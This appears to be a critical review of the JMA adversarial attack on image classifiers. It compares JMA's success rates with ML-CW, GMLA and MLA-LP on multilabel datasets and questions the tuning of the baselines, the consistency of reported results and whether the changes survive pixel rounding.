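The time limit may have lowered the success rates of the slowest attacks. ML-CW averaged 50 minutes per image on GTSRB, close to the one-hour limit. The limit probably had little effect on the bit-level attack, since its success rates on GTSRB and MNIST nearly match those Zhang and colleagues reported. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a success rate of 31% on GTSRB, compared with 42% in their study at the same budget.

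Tondi and colleagues left out PGD and AutoAttack because these attacks would need a suitable loss for codewords and multiple labels. Such a loss already existed for codewords. Tramèr and colleagues had used PGD with the margin loss on class scores to reduce a codeword ensemble's accuracy to below 5%. A targeted version of this attack would have been a good test of whether an attack needs the Jacobian, or only a thorough search and a loss that avoids saturation.

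### Flipping many labels

JMA's largest gains are on multilabel classifiers. In the first VOC2012 test, on an Inception v3 network, the target label vectors came from the training set and differed from the image's own labels in 2.1 places on average. JMA and ML-CW both succeeded on every image, but JMA was about 64 times faster.

In the harder tests, Tondi and colleagues chose at random which of the 20 labels to flip. An attack succeeded only if all 20 labels matched the target.

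| Labels to flip | JMA | ML-CW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 72% |
| 20 | 26% | 0% |

With 200 images per test, the difference at five labels could be due to chance, but the difference at ten is too large for that. ML-CW flipped ten labels on 72% of the images, although the paper's abstract describes this as "out of reach" of earlier attacks. MLA-LP failed on every image even with only five labels to flip, and so did GMLA, the attack of Mahmood and Elhamifar.

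Flipping all 20 labels was difficult for JMA too. It never succeeded within 200 iterations and succeeded on 3% of images within 1,000. Reaching the 26% success rate took 2,000 iterations, or about 28 minutes per successful image, and the typical change was 8.6 brightness steps. Flipping every label requires removing every object the classifier recognises and adding all the others, which may put many labels in conflict. JMA still set 68% of the individual labels to the target value.

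ML-CW flipped less than 9% of the labels in this test. Qingquan Song's group had used it to flip about 95% on the same dataset, also with an Inception v3 network. The two groups trained their networks with different losses and used different attack settings. Tondi and colleagues started the search for $c$ at 0.01 or 0.5, while Song's group started at 100,000. ML-CW might therefore have flipped more labels in this test with better settings.

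Saturation may also have given JMA an advantage. Tondi and colleagues describe ML-CW with a loss on logits, but the original formula uses sigmoid outputs. They ran the published code, and if it follows the original formula, ML-CW had much smaller gradients for labels the network predicted confidently. Running both attacks on logits would show how much of JMA's lead comes from its use of the Jacobian.

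### Larger sets of labels

The next tests used MS-COCO, with 80 labels, and NUS-WIDE, with 81. Each attack had to flip ten random labels and leave the rest unchanged. JMA succeeded on every image in both datasets. On MS-COCO, ML-CW succeeded on very few images against a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It succeeded on none against Swin-B, a type of transformer. On NUS-WIDE, only JMA succeeded on any image.

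JMA failed on 12% of VOC2012 images when it had to flip the same number of labels, so having more labels in total doesn't necessarily make the task harder, and the network seems to matter more.

After ML-CW attacked Swin-B, between 75% and 80% of individual labels matched the target, apparently counted over all 80 labels. An unaltered image already matches about 87.5% of them, because only ten have to change. ML-CW therefore left the labels further from the target than they were at the start, which suggests unsuitable settings or a search that didn't converge.

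Random flips can also produce inconsistent labels, such as "car" without "vehicle", which is unfair to GMLA because it is designed to keep labels consistent. Tondi and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on NUS-WIDE. When the target vectors came from real images, JMA succeeded on all of them and GMLA on 20%. When the goal was to remove every label, JMA again always succeeded and GMLA succeeded 48% of the time. In both tests, GMLA still counted as failing if a single unrelated label changed, although its developers accepted a few such changes.

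Tondi and colleagues also attacked newer networks trained on VOC2012. The published ML-CW results for two of them, one based on a vision transformer and one on CLIP, are identical except for the running time. Two networks this different are unlikely to produce the same results, so at least one set is probably a copying error, and neither can be used to compare ML-CW with JMA.

### Would the altered images survive rounding?

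JMA's multilabel changes are so small that saving the image could undo them. In the VOC2012 test with 2.1 flips, the smallest mean squared error was 0.0000022, or a typical change of 0.4 brightness steps, so rounding to whole steps would return most values to their originals. When JMA removed all labels on NUS-WIDE, the typical change was 0.2 steps.

Unlike LOTS and the Carlini-Wagner attack, JMA's printed algorithm has no rounding step, so these success rates probably apply to images with fractional pixel values. An attacker could aim for a larger change that would survive rounding. With $\epsilon = 1$, JMA still succeeded on every image in the same VOC2012 test, and the typical change was about 1.5 steps.

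Such small changes don't prove that multilabel classifiers are easier to attack than codeword networks, because the multilabel classifiers' images are also larger. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the distortion needed to attack one-hot networks at several image sizes. As the images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the mean squared error needed for 90% success fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures. Those figures are for untargeted attacks, but targeted attacks also became easier on larger images.

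### Independent tests

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues include three of JMA's four developers, but their experiments use PGD. Chen and colleagues introduced their label-only attack MLA-CoE in November 2026 and briefly listed earlier white-box multilabel attacks, including ML-CW and MLA-LP but not JMA. No other group seems to have published a test of JMA, so all the evidence for its advantage comes from its developers. They have released their code and trained networks, so others could rerun the comparisons with better-tuned versions of the older attacks.
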